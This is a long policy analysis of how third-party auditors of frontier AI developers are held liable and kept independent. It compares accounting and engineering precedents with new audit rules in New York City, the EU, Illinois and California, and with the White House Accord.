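The British rule comes from the House of Lords' *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in a company called Fidelity and then took it over. Fidelity's audited accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £1.3 million when it had lost more than £400,000, according to E-Law Resources' *Caparo Industries plc v Dickman*. The judges thought it highly likely that investors would use the accounts to decide whether to buy shares, but held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty of care. In their view, the law requires audits so that shareholders can jointly supervise the directors, not to help anyone choose investments.

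These cases are all about lost money, and courts have been more generous to people with physical injuries. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. In 1998 the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who had certified a light aircraft as fit to fly owed a duty of care to a passenger injured when it crashed. A patient harmed by a faulty AI model might therefore have a better claim against its auditor than the hospital would. The California court's point about bargaining is also weaker against a patient, who can't demand their own tests as a large hospital can.

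The patient would still have to prove that the audit made a difference. This means showing that a careful auditor would have found the fault, and that the developer would then have fixed it or held the model back in time to prevent the injury. If the developer had a record of ignoring its evaluators, even a very bad audit might not have caused the harm.

### What investors can claim by statute

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gave American investors stronger rights than the courts had. A company that sells shares to the public must file a registration statement, and buyers can sue if it contains an important falsehood. The defendants can include any accountant who agreed to be named as having certified the false part. Buyers don't have to prove that the accountant was negligent. To avoid liability, the accountant must prove that it investigated properly and had good reason to believe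 the statement.

Only people who bought the securities can sue, and they can't recover more than the amount of the offering. If a company is raising $200 million, its auditor knows before signing that it could owe these buyers at most $200 million, so the liability is much more predictable than the kind that worried Cardozo.

Other provisions cover more documents but are harder for investors to use. Section 18 of the 1934 Securities Exchange Act applies to false statements in filings with the SEC. The investor must have relied on the statement, and the auditor can avoid liability by proving that it acted in good faith and didn't know the statement was false. Section 10(b) of the same law is broader still, but investors must prove fraud or something close to it.

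Section 11 also covers engineers and other professionals whose work gives their statements authority. If an AI developer cited a safety audit in its registration statement with the auditor's consent, the auditor might owe damages to investors. People who were injured by the model but didn't own shares couldn't sue under Section 11.

### The penalty for FTX's auditor

A regulator can punish an auditor whether or not investors sue. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its auditor was Prager Metis, the 59th-largest accounting firm in the United States according to CFO Brew's *SEC settlement airs dirty laundry of former FTX auditor Prager Metis* (2024). The SEC (2024) alleged that the firm had falsely claimed in two reports on FTX to have followed auditing standards. It also alleged that the firm hadn't properly considered whether it was competent to do the work, and had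 missed the danger in FTX's relationship with a hedge fund that FTX's chief executive controlled. The SEC's complaint, quoted in Accounting Today's *Prager Metis to pay $1.95M for FTX audits, independence violations*, alleged that the partner in charge "fundamentally did not understand FTX".

Prager Metis settled without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay a $745,000 penalty, hire a consultant to review its procedures and accept limits on taking new audit clients. According to the SEC, FTX had defrauded investors of billions of dollars. The penalty would be less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar lost even if the loss were only $1 billion.

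Scholl calls the $745,000 fine insubstantial. A fine isn't meant to compensate investors, who can sue separately, and the limits on new clients may have cost the firm more than the fine did. But in DeAngelo's model, a fine of that size would on its own deter only an auditor who stood to gain less than $745,000 by keeping quiet, even if the auditor was certain to be caught.

The SEC also settled a separate case over the firm's contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations. The contracts required clients to cover certain losses the firm might suffer from the work, so the firm was not independent under SEC rules. An auditor whose client covers such losses has less reason to avoid mistakes and more reason to stay on good terms with the client. A small AI evaluator might reasonably want the same protection from a developer, since one lawsuit could ruin it, but this would make it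 more dependent on the company it is assessing.

### Breast implants and a dam

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. A German certification firm, TÜV Rheinland, had approved PIP's quality system under European rules. Its inspectors announced their visits in advance, and PIP's staff hid the evidence before they arrived. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, and PIP soon went bankrupt. Hundreds of thousands of women had the implants, and many sought compensation from TÜV Rheinland.

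Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 from the certifier TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have noticed the fraud if it had looked at the invoices and delivery notes of the implant maker, PIP. In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or inspect business records, and had to investigate only when there was evidence that a product might not meet the rules. The court left compensation to national law, and Schmitt lost in Germany. In 2021, however, a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent, which opened the way to compensation for many other women. Newer European rules require unannounced inspections of medical device makers at least once every five years.

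A different German firm, TÜV SÜD, certified a dam that held mining waste near Brumadinho in Brazil. The dam collapsed in January 2019 and killed 270 people. In May 2018, one of TÜV SÜD's engineers had warned in an email that the dam seemed unlikely to meet one of its safety targets, and that strictly they couldn't sign the certificate. He expected the dam's owner, the mining company Vale, to press them to sign, and TÜV SÜD signed in September. According to Brazilian prosecutors, Vale had replaced another firm that refused to certify the dam.

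Vale agreed in 2021 to pay 37.7 billion reais, then about $7 billion, to repair the damage. Prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, including five from TÜV SÜD. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility and says its certificate complied with the law and technical standards of the time.

PIP deceived its certifier, so a legal duty to make surprise visits and check invoices might have exposed the fraud. TÜV SÜD's engineers already had the worrying result, so more inspections would not have helped if they were willing to sign anyway. The threat of a personal penalty might have deterred them, especially an engineer whose career depended on a client as large as Vale. Vale had to pay despite its certificate, so the victims did not need to win a case against the auditor to be compensated.

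### Ratings that nobody could print

In the United States, credit rating agencies were long exempt from Section 11, so a company could quote its bond rating in a registration statement without making the agency liable to investors as an auditor would be. After the generous ratings that preceded the 2008 crash, Congress removed the exemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010.

Section 11 applies only to experts who consent to be named, and the three largest agencies refused. SEC rules often required lenders that bundle car loans and other debts into bonds to include the ratings in their filings for public sales. The lenders couldn't do this without the agencies' consent, so new public sales stalled. The day after the president signed the law, the SEC told Ford's finance company that it could leave the ratings out for six months. That November, the SEC extended this permission indefinitely.

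The agencies kept rating bonds, and investors could still look up the ratings. The law had removed ratings from the only documents where they would have created the new liability.

Accounting firms have worked under Section 11 for decades, so the liability is bearable. But they can charge for the risk because a company can't sell shares to the public without audited accounts. Rating agencies could earn their fees without accepting the liability, and most AI evaluators are in the same position. If signing an audit made them liable and the law didn't require a signed audit, they could call the same work "research" or report only to the developer. Careful evaluators might refuse to sign under unlimited liability, but evaluators might sign too easily if the penalty were as small as the one for FTX's auditor.

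### How little an AI auditor can lose

Liability can deter an auditor only up to the value of its assets. Even METR's $71 million in commitments from donors is tiny compared with Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, and a serious AI accident could easily cost more than all specialist evaluators together could pay.

Suppose an auditor has $20 million, and $2 million of extra testing would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The testing is worth 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million, to the people a disaster would harm. But the auditor can lose at most $20 million, so the testing is worth only 0.5% of that, or $100,000, to the auditor. An auditor that cared only about money wouldn't pay for it. Making the auditor liable for the full $10 billion would change nothing, because it would still go bankrupt after the first $20 million.

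Extra testing would reduce expected losses by $50 million for a developer that could afford to pay the whole $10 billion, so the developer would have good reason to pay for it. Liability therefore does more good if it falls on the developer, at least for the largest harms. The auditor's liability can still deter carelessness that leads to smaller harms.

### Caps, insurance and the standard of care

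The law could cap how much an auditor owes. Germany caps the liability of a listed company's auditor at €16 million for ordinary negligence. In 2021 it raised the cap from €4 million, after the payments company Wirecard collapsed with €1.9 billion missing. The cap doesn't apply if the auditor acted deliberately or was grossly negligent.

A fixed cap on liability would let a small evaluator plan for the most it could owe and let an insurer price the risk. But victims would bear any loss above the cap, and Accenture could easily afford an amount that would bankrupt a nonprofit. Linking the cap to the audit fee would suit commercial auditors better, but it would set METR's liability at zero because METR charges nothing.

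Another way to limit liability is to make auditors pay only for their share of the blame. Since 1995, American securities law has generally done this for auditors who didn't knowingly break the law. An auditor found 10% responsible for a $500 million loss would owe $50 million. Under the older rule, it could have owed the entire $500 million if its client was bankrupt. The change is fairer to the auditor, but it moves the risk of the client's bankruptcy to the victims.

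Compulsory insurance would give victims more money to claim and give insurers a reason to check the auditor's work. If the auditor in the invented example had a $500 million policy, halving the chance of disaster would save its insurer $2.5 million on average. The extra testing costs less than that, so the insurer might require it. In practice, insurers have little experience of AI disasters to help them estimate these chances. They might refuse to cover auditors, or exclude the catastrophes that matter most.

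The law must also define a careless audit. Under a negligence standard, an evaluator is liable for failing to do what a competent auditor would have done, not just because a disaster followed. Business groups that opposed a separate California bill on AI auditors argued that such auditors should face legal consequences for negligence, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

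Courts would struggle to apply this standard while evaluators still disagree about methods. The investors' expert in the Osborne case found more than 40 faults in the audit, and the California Supreme Court remarked that few audits would escape criticism in hindsight. Detailed official standards would make rulings easier to predict. But if they required as little as the old European rules on medical devices, an AI evaluator could follow them and still miss an obvious fraud.

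### Safe harbours for auditors

A safe harbour shields auditors from liability if they meet stated conditions. Brundage and colleagues want "targeted" safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing. These would protect only auditors who follow established best practices, and lawmakers would have to design them so that someone remains legally responsible for harm from AI.

AI evaluators face two kinds of lawsuit. A developer might sue over a breach of its terms of use, or over a report that allegedly reveals confidential information. Protecting evaluators from these lawsuits would make it easier to publish bad news without limiting victims' rights. But someone harmed by a model might sue because the evaluator missed the danger, and protecting the evaluator in that case would take away the victim's right to sue it.

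The second kind of protection therefore needs stricter conditions. Suppose two evaluators fail to discover that a developer's monitoring stopped working in July. One asked for the July logs, was refused, and disclosed the refusal on the first page of its report. The other never asked for the logs and wrote that the monitoring worked. A good safe harbour would protect the first evaluator but allow claims against the other. It could also require auditors to disclose their conflicts of interest and keep their working papers, and exclude anyone who knowingly made a false statement.

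Even a well-designed safe harbour could turn into a checklist, since auditors would concentrate on whatever protected them. Somebody would also have to decide whether an auditor had met its conditions. An audit oversight body could do this outside court, whereas a judge would need expert witnesses and might take years.

If auditors had this protection, the developer would have to remain liable. International nuclear liability treaties similarly direct victims' claims to the plant's operator, which must have insurance or other funds to pay them. Suppliers then don't each have to insure against the same accident.

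### Shields for developers that pass

The nonprofit Fathom has proposed partial protection from lawsuits for developers themselves. As Scholl describes the plan, the government would set the safety results it wants and license private "independent verification organisations". Developers could choose to join, and would get the protection if they passed a licensed organisation's checks. The idea resembles a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

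The protection is meant to persuade developers to join a voluntary scheme. Fathom argues that private experts could update their standards much faster than lawmakers can amend a statute. A group of scholars supported California's version of the idea in Fathom's *Open Letter*, calling it novel and promising.

That version was Senate Bill 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 with Fathom as its sponsor. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) analyses its early text. California's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the certificate would have given the developer, and any company that used the model, a complete defence to a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

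The committee's staff gave the example of a company that buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars. The company notices serious safety problems but still puts the cars on the road, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have made either the company or the developer pay, and the only penalty for the certifier was losing its official status.

Staff called this a "dangerous gap in consumer protection". They thought a developer with a certificate would have little financial reason to keep looking for problems. A company using the model would even have had a reason not to look for them, because it would lose its protection only if someone proved that it meant to cause harm. Staff also expected certifiers to compete for customers by lowering their standards. Fathom, which was asking for the law, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations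 could qualify as certifiers and that it was one of them, so the law would create demand for a service Fathom might provide.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued that no shield was necessary. A developer can already show a court that it followed good standards, and the court can decide whether that was careful enough. This gives developers some benefit from a rigorous audit without making a poor audit a complete defence. But it doesn't give them the certainty before a trial that might persuade them to join.

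McNerney agreed to weaken the liability shield in April 2025. Under the new wording, a certificate would create only a presumption that the developer had taken proper care, which an injured person could overcome with evidence such as internal emails. Companies that used the model would lose their protection. Because the bar for overcoming the presumption was low, the change would have been fairer to victims but less attractive to developers.

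By January 2026, the bill summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) no longer listed any protection for developers, although a cost estimate in the same document still mentioned the presumption. In July the bill instead provided for a state commission to write standards for AI audits, and failing to meet a standard would not by itself make a company liable. The legislature later passed the bill, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

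Besides objecting to the shield, Scholl expects licensed certifiers to check only the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and price. In Hadfield and Clark's version, a private regulator could impose meaningful penalties on a developer, but he says a certifier's only real sanction under Fathom's plan would be to withdraw approval, and it would then lose the client's fees. Supporters can answer that a lenient certifier would risk its licence. But if only a handful of organisations were qualified, a government would hesitate to close one.

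Shielding certified developers from lawsuits would also increase the pressure on auditors. A certificate that prevents a billion-dollar lawsuit is worth far more to a developer than one that only reassures customers, so the developer would have more reason to look for a lenient auditor and to threaten a strict one.

### When nobody has to pay

Each of these protections can seem reasonable on its own. The table compares what happens when a certified AI model injures someone after a careless audit.

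| | The auditor can be sued | The auditor is protected |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer can be sued** | Victims can claim from either, and both have reason to be careful | Victims can still claim from the developer, and small auditors can stay in business |
| **The developer is protected** | Victims depend on an auditor that may have very little money | Victims get nothing |

A law that shields developers from liability could leave some victims without a claim, even if it doesn't mention auditors. The Restatement rule and *Caparo* already prevent most third parties from suing an auditor for financial losses, so the shield might remove the only claim they had. Adding a safe harbour for auditors would extend the problem to physical injuries.

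If lawmakers want to shield developers anyway, they can compensate victims another way. Congress did this for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It largely protected manufacturers from lawsuits and created a fund that injured people can claim from without proving negligence. A small tax on each dose pays for it. A levy on AI developers could support a similar fund. But vaccine injuries are rare and happen one at a time, so the vaccine fund can build up between claims. A single AI disaster could use up years of contributions in a day, and the government would have to decide in advance whether taxpayers would cover the rest.

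## What do laws and commitments require of AI audits, and what have the first required audits produced?

Most legal requirements for AI audits have not yet produced any reports. A New York City law on hiring software and a European Union law on large online platforms have been producing audit reports for some time. Neither law concerns frontier developers, but both let the audited company choose and pay its auditor, as the newest AI laws do.

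### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote to have had it audited for bias within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, describes the law as the first in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms.

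The audit consists mostly of calculating impact ratios. For each sex, race and ethnic group, and for combinations of them, the auditor finds the share of candidates the software selects and divides it by the share for the group selected at the highest rate. If the software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.70. A ratio below 0.80 is a common warning sign of discrimination, according to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 Statistics*.

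But the law doesn't specify what employers must do if the audit finds bias (Pivot Point Security, 2026). An employer could post a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software, though ordinary discrimination law would still apply. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and doesn't test whether the software picks people who are good at the job.

The city's rules define an independent auditor as one that can judge objectively and impartially. They exclude anyone who has helped to use, develop or distribute the software, and anyone who, during the audit, works for or has a significant financial interest in the employer or the software's vendor. The rules don't mention auditors who hope to get a job afterwards or who need next year's contract. No public body licenses these auditors.

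Even an honest audit can mislead candidates, because an employer may rely on figures that combine its own data with those of the vendor's other customers. Suppose the software selects 200 of 1,000 men but only 100 of 1,000 women for one employer, a ratio of 0.50. For the vendor's other customers, it selects 20% of 9,000 men and 20% of 9,000 women. The combined selection rates are 20% for men and 19% for women, so the employer can post a ratio of 0.95 although its own is 0.50.

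For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that they had posted only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because it mostly covers software whose score counts for more than any other factor or can overrule a human decision. Each employer decides whether its own software meets that test, so outsiders can't tell an employer that uses such software and posts nothing from one that doesn't use it. The paper calls this "null compliance".

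Nearly all the posted audits had ratios above 0.80. Hiring software may usually be that fair, but employers with worse results may also have decided that the law didn't apply to them. The posted audits therefore can't show how fair hiring software in the city is.

### One problem or seventeen

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published a review of the department's work. His staff examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential breaches, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the department's reviews and its handling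 of complaints.

The department had particular trouble when an employer didn't disclose its use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Candidates often don't know that software has screened them, so they can't help the department much. An employer that ignored the law completely was therefore harder to catch than one that posted an incomplete audit. Fines are also small, starting at $500 and rising to $1,500, although each day of use can count as a separate violation.

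The Comptroller made 13 recommendations that may improve enforcement. His staff checked the department, much as PCAOB inspectors check accounting firms, but nobody is responsible for routinely repeating the audits, the way engineers in Gujarat repeated pollution readings.

### Europe's audits of online platforms

Companies have less discretion to decide that the EU's Digital Services Act doesn't apply to them, because the European Commission designates the online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. Under Article 37, each of them must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing and reducing the risks its service creates, such as those to children and elections.

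Article 37 also has stricter rules on independence than New York City:

- The auditor can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards.
- It can't audit the same company under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee can't depend on the result.

The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's questions. The auditor then gives an opinion, which must be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and explains anything it couldn't examine. Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements. The company then has a month to set out how it will make them or to justify doing something else.

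The company must publish both the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential information from the published version, but the Commission and the national regulator receive the full text.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Large accounting and consulting firms did most of the audits, and many of the overall opinions were negative. That is an encouraging sign that auditors don't approve whatever a paying client does, but under the Commission's detailed audit rules, one negative conclusion on a single duty makes the overall opinion negative. Auditors often gave a negative opinion to a company that they found had met most of its duties. The overall opinion alone therefore doesn't show whether a company failed once or repeatedly.

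A negative opinion also does less harm to a platform than to a company that needs clean accounts to sell shares. It doesn't bring an automatic fine or stop the service from operating, so an auditor is less likely to anger its client by giving one. It is harder to judge whether a platform has met a vague duty, such as doing enough to reduce risks to elections. For these duties, auditors often had to use benchmarks that the platform had supplied. They could report that the company had followed a sensible process without establishing that its service was any safer.

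The Commission can investigate companies itself, without depending on these auditors to catch offenders, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act was €120 million, against X in December 2025. It had opened that investigation two years earlier, before the first audit reports existed.

### Illinois's annual audits from 2028

Illinois has passed the first American law that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors. The state House approved it 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that neither California's nor New York's frontier law has a similar requirement.

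The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would be exempt from the audit requirement, however capable its model was.

Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, protects the model from theft and manages its use inside the company. From 1 January 2028, the developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on these frameworks. The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, describes any important departures and assesses its internal controls.

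This audit checks whether a developer met its obligations, not whether its models are safe. A developer that committed in its framework to test for weapons knowledge before every release would keep that commitment even if it ran a poor test each time. An auditor could criticise the test when assessing internal controls, but the Act doesn't set a standard that the test must meet.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays it, though the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other. The Act doesn't define this phrase, and some of today's evaluators would test its limits:

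- Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic if Anthropic still held shares in it. The rule wouldn't stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor.
- Faculty couldn't audit Anthropic if Accenture's business alliance with the company counts as a financial interest, which isn't clear.
- METR's free computing credits might also count on a strict reading.

The Act has no equivalent of the European rules on consulting work and changing auditors. Auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest in the report and name everyone who worked on it. They must also have shown that they are competent to do the audit, but no public body licenses them or inspects their work.

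The Act gives auditors a right to access that today's evaluators have to negotiate. The developer must provide everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can make the auditor read sensitive material on its premises and can restrict note-taking. Nobody has the specific job of settling disputes over what is necessary. The attorney general could argue in court that an audit done without an important document didn't meet the Act's requirements, but that might take years.

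The Act also protects employees who report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general, the state's emergency management agency, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside auditors, which might worry engineers after OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy. The developer can redact material for reasons such as protecting trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can. This requirement should prevent a repeat of METR and Redwood Research's review of OpenAI's monitoring, where the reviewers couldn't independently disclose the redactions. But the Act entitles the attorney general only to the redacted report, so the attorney general could object to excessive redactions but has no automatic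 right to see what was removed. European regulators have that right for audits of platforms.

A developer can still release a model after an unfavorable audit report. But it can be liable for breaking its own framework, and an auditor who reports such a breach gives the attorney general evidence for a lawsuit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's sales, which is a weak deterrent. The penalty still gives the developer a reason to prefer a less thorough auditor.

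### Optional auditors in California and a code in Europe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026, but neither creates a duty like the one in Illinois. One of them, SB 813, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. The final text drops the liability shield in the early drafts, and an audit counts only as relevant evidence in court.

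California's test of independence is broader than Illinois's in that the agency must consider whether an auditor is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. An evaluator that couldn't work without a developer's free computing credits might fail that test. An auditor can charge the company market rates, as long as its fee doesn't depend on the result. Unlike Illinois, California also requires the agency to create a procedure for withdrawing a designation, for instance over conflicts of interest, false statements or poor record-keeping.

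The public might learn little from an audit under SB 813. A designated auditor must send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and on any funding changes relevant to its independence, but the law doesn't require the auditor to publish its findings on each company.

The other law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. The California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier version described the covered audits as those that a state statute required an independent auditor to carry out. A register can help customers find auditors, but it won't lead a reluctant developer to hire one.

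New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it and other frameworks as generally requiring developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. A New York developer that hires an evaluator still has to agree with it by contract on the evaluator's independence, access and right to publish.

The EU addresses outside evaluation of AI in both a law and a voluntary code. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but does not require them. MINT Research relays AVERI's view that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. These accounts are compatible because the code applies only to developers that choose to sign it. The code is one way for developers to show that they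 comply with the AI Act.

These terms exempt a developer from outside evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or if it has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Because there are so few evaluators, developers might use the second exemption often, and the Commission's AI Office would have to judge whether they had searched properly. The office receives developers' full reports on their models, but the public may get only a summary.

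By August 2026, federal lawmakers were also proposing third-party auditors (Whitford, 2026, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*). Their proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is not yet law. Illinois will let developers follow designated federal rules instead of its own only if the federal rules include independent audits at least as demanding as the state's.

### The White House Accord

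On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord as a one-page agreement that nobody can enforce in court, though its measures might later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign.

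Each company promised four layers of checks, according to Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The company would monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and a separate internal team would check whether that monitoring worked. An independent external auditor or evaluator would then assess the same controls. A committee of independent directors would receive both sets of findings and make sure the company fixed any problems.

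The Accord's audit design is better than Illinois's in two ways. The auditor looks at whether the safeguards work, not just whether the company has followed a framework, and its findings go to directors with a duty to act on them. The Illinois Act doesn't mention sending the audit to the board. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. The companies agreed to develop standards together, so they will help write the criteria for their own audits. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of the terms as "police yourselves".

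The White House hasn't been open about its own checks either. In August, it had no plans to publish the framework it had developed for vetting frontier models before release, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). If a developer announced that its model had passed, customers wouldn't know what the checks were.

State law could make some of the Accord enforceable. The framework Illinois requires of a developer must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and Illinois can penalise a developer that breaks its own framework. If one of the six companies included its promise of an outside auditor in that framework, the state could penalise it for breaking the promise, so a cautious company lawyer might advise leaving the promise out.

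| | Illinois | California's SB 813 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | Auditors that apply for designation | Large frontier developers | Developers that sign | The six signatories |
| Is an outside check compulsory? | Yes, every year from 2028 | No | No | For signatories, with exceptions | Promised but unenforceable |
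| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer |
| What it examines | Compliance with the Act, and internal controls | AI risks and controls | Not set | The model's most serious risks | Whether safeguards work |
| Who sees the result | Officials and the public, with redactions | No duty to publish | Not set | The AI Office, and the public in summary if at all | A committee of directors |
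| What follows a bad result | Possible penalty for breaking the framework | Possible evidence in a lawsuit | Not set | Possible action by the AI Office | Directors should see that the company fixes it |

All of these arrangements leave the choice of auditor to the developer. MINT Research reports that Miles Brundage of AVERI, when asked how auditing should work on a larger scale, suggested a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". AVERI nevertheless endorsed the Illinois bill, which lets developers both select and pay their auditors.

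### Does voluntary evaluation displace regulation?

Some people who want strict limits on AI think that voluntary evaluation does more harm than good. They argue that a test makes the public safer only if failing it has consequences, and that without a law the developer decides what those are. They also say that evaluation takes up money and talented people that could have gone into campaigning for a law, and that politicians can point to evaluators' reports as a sign that somebody is already dealing with the problem.

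These critics also object that voluntary evaluation puts the burden of proof on outsiders. A drug company must show that a drug is safe and effective before selling it, whereas an AI developer can carry on unless an outsider shows that its model is dangerous. Evaluators usually can't prove that a model is safe, so their silence is easily mistaken for approval. And an evaluator that hopes to get access to the next model has a reason not to campaign for rules that developers dislike.

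The White House Accord is the best recent evidence for this view. NPR reports that the document signalled that the government would not regulate for now, and the companies could tell the public that they had accepted outside auditors without risking a penalty. But Trump already favoured rapid AI development, so the accord may not have displaced any federal audit law.

Illinois is evidence that voluntary evaluation doesn't have to hold back compulsory audits. Its legislators voted almost unanimously to require audits while voluntary evaluation was growing quickly, and an organisation that carries out evaluations supported them. The sponsors of the frontier laws in California, Illinois and New York also don't seem to think voluntary measures compete with legislation. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked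 developers to agree at once on a way to pace their work that outsiders could verify, but said this wouldn't replace action by governments, which they expected to move more slowly than AI. They may be right about their own legislatures, but politicians who don't want to act may still use voluntary measures as a reason not to.

Defenders of evaluation reply that an audit law needs people who know how to do the audits. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety, and such experience has come largely from voluntary work. In New York City, which had a law, auditors and a regulator but not enough expertise, the regulator missed most of the potential breaches.

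Voluntary projects can also solve practical problems for future audits before a law depends on the solutions. In the summer of 2026, AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside a secure enclave on Google's cloud, which hid the test questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. MINT Research reports that the computing cost little extra, and that legal agreements and code review took most of the effort. The method isn't ready for the largest models. The test model was small enough to run on a single chip, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was secure. Google received a confidential report, but no safety score was published, so customers learned nothing about the model from the project.

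The history of drug regulation partly supports both sides. American officials had been reviewing evidence of new drugs' safety since 1938, so when Congress made companies prove in 1962 that drugs also worked, experienced staff made the stricter law easier to carry out. But Congress passed that law only after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in other countries.

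The reply about building capacity has a weakness, because voluntary work also creates habits. Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and frontier AI has few of either. If auditors in 2028 usually make a short visit to see records the developer has chosen, an auditor could defend a weak audit as common practice. Daniel Kokotajlo therefore wants the law to settle both whether evaluations happen and how extensive they must be, according to NPR.

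Evaluators can help lawmakers do this by publishing the terms they were offered and the requests developers refused. Transluce's agreement to publish OpenAI's refusals is useful because each refusal shows lawmakers where auditors may need a legal right of access.
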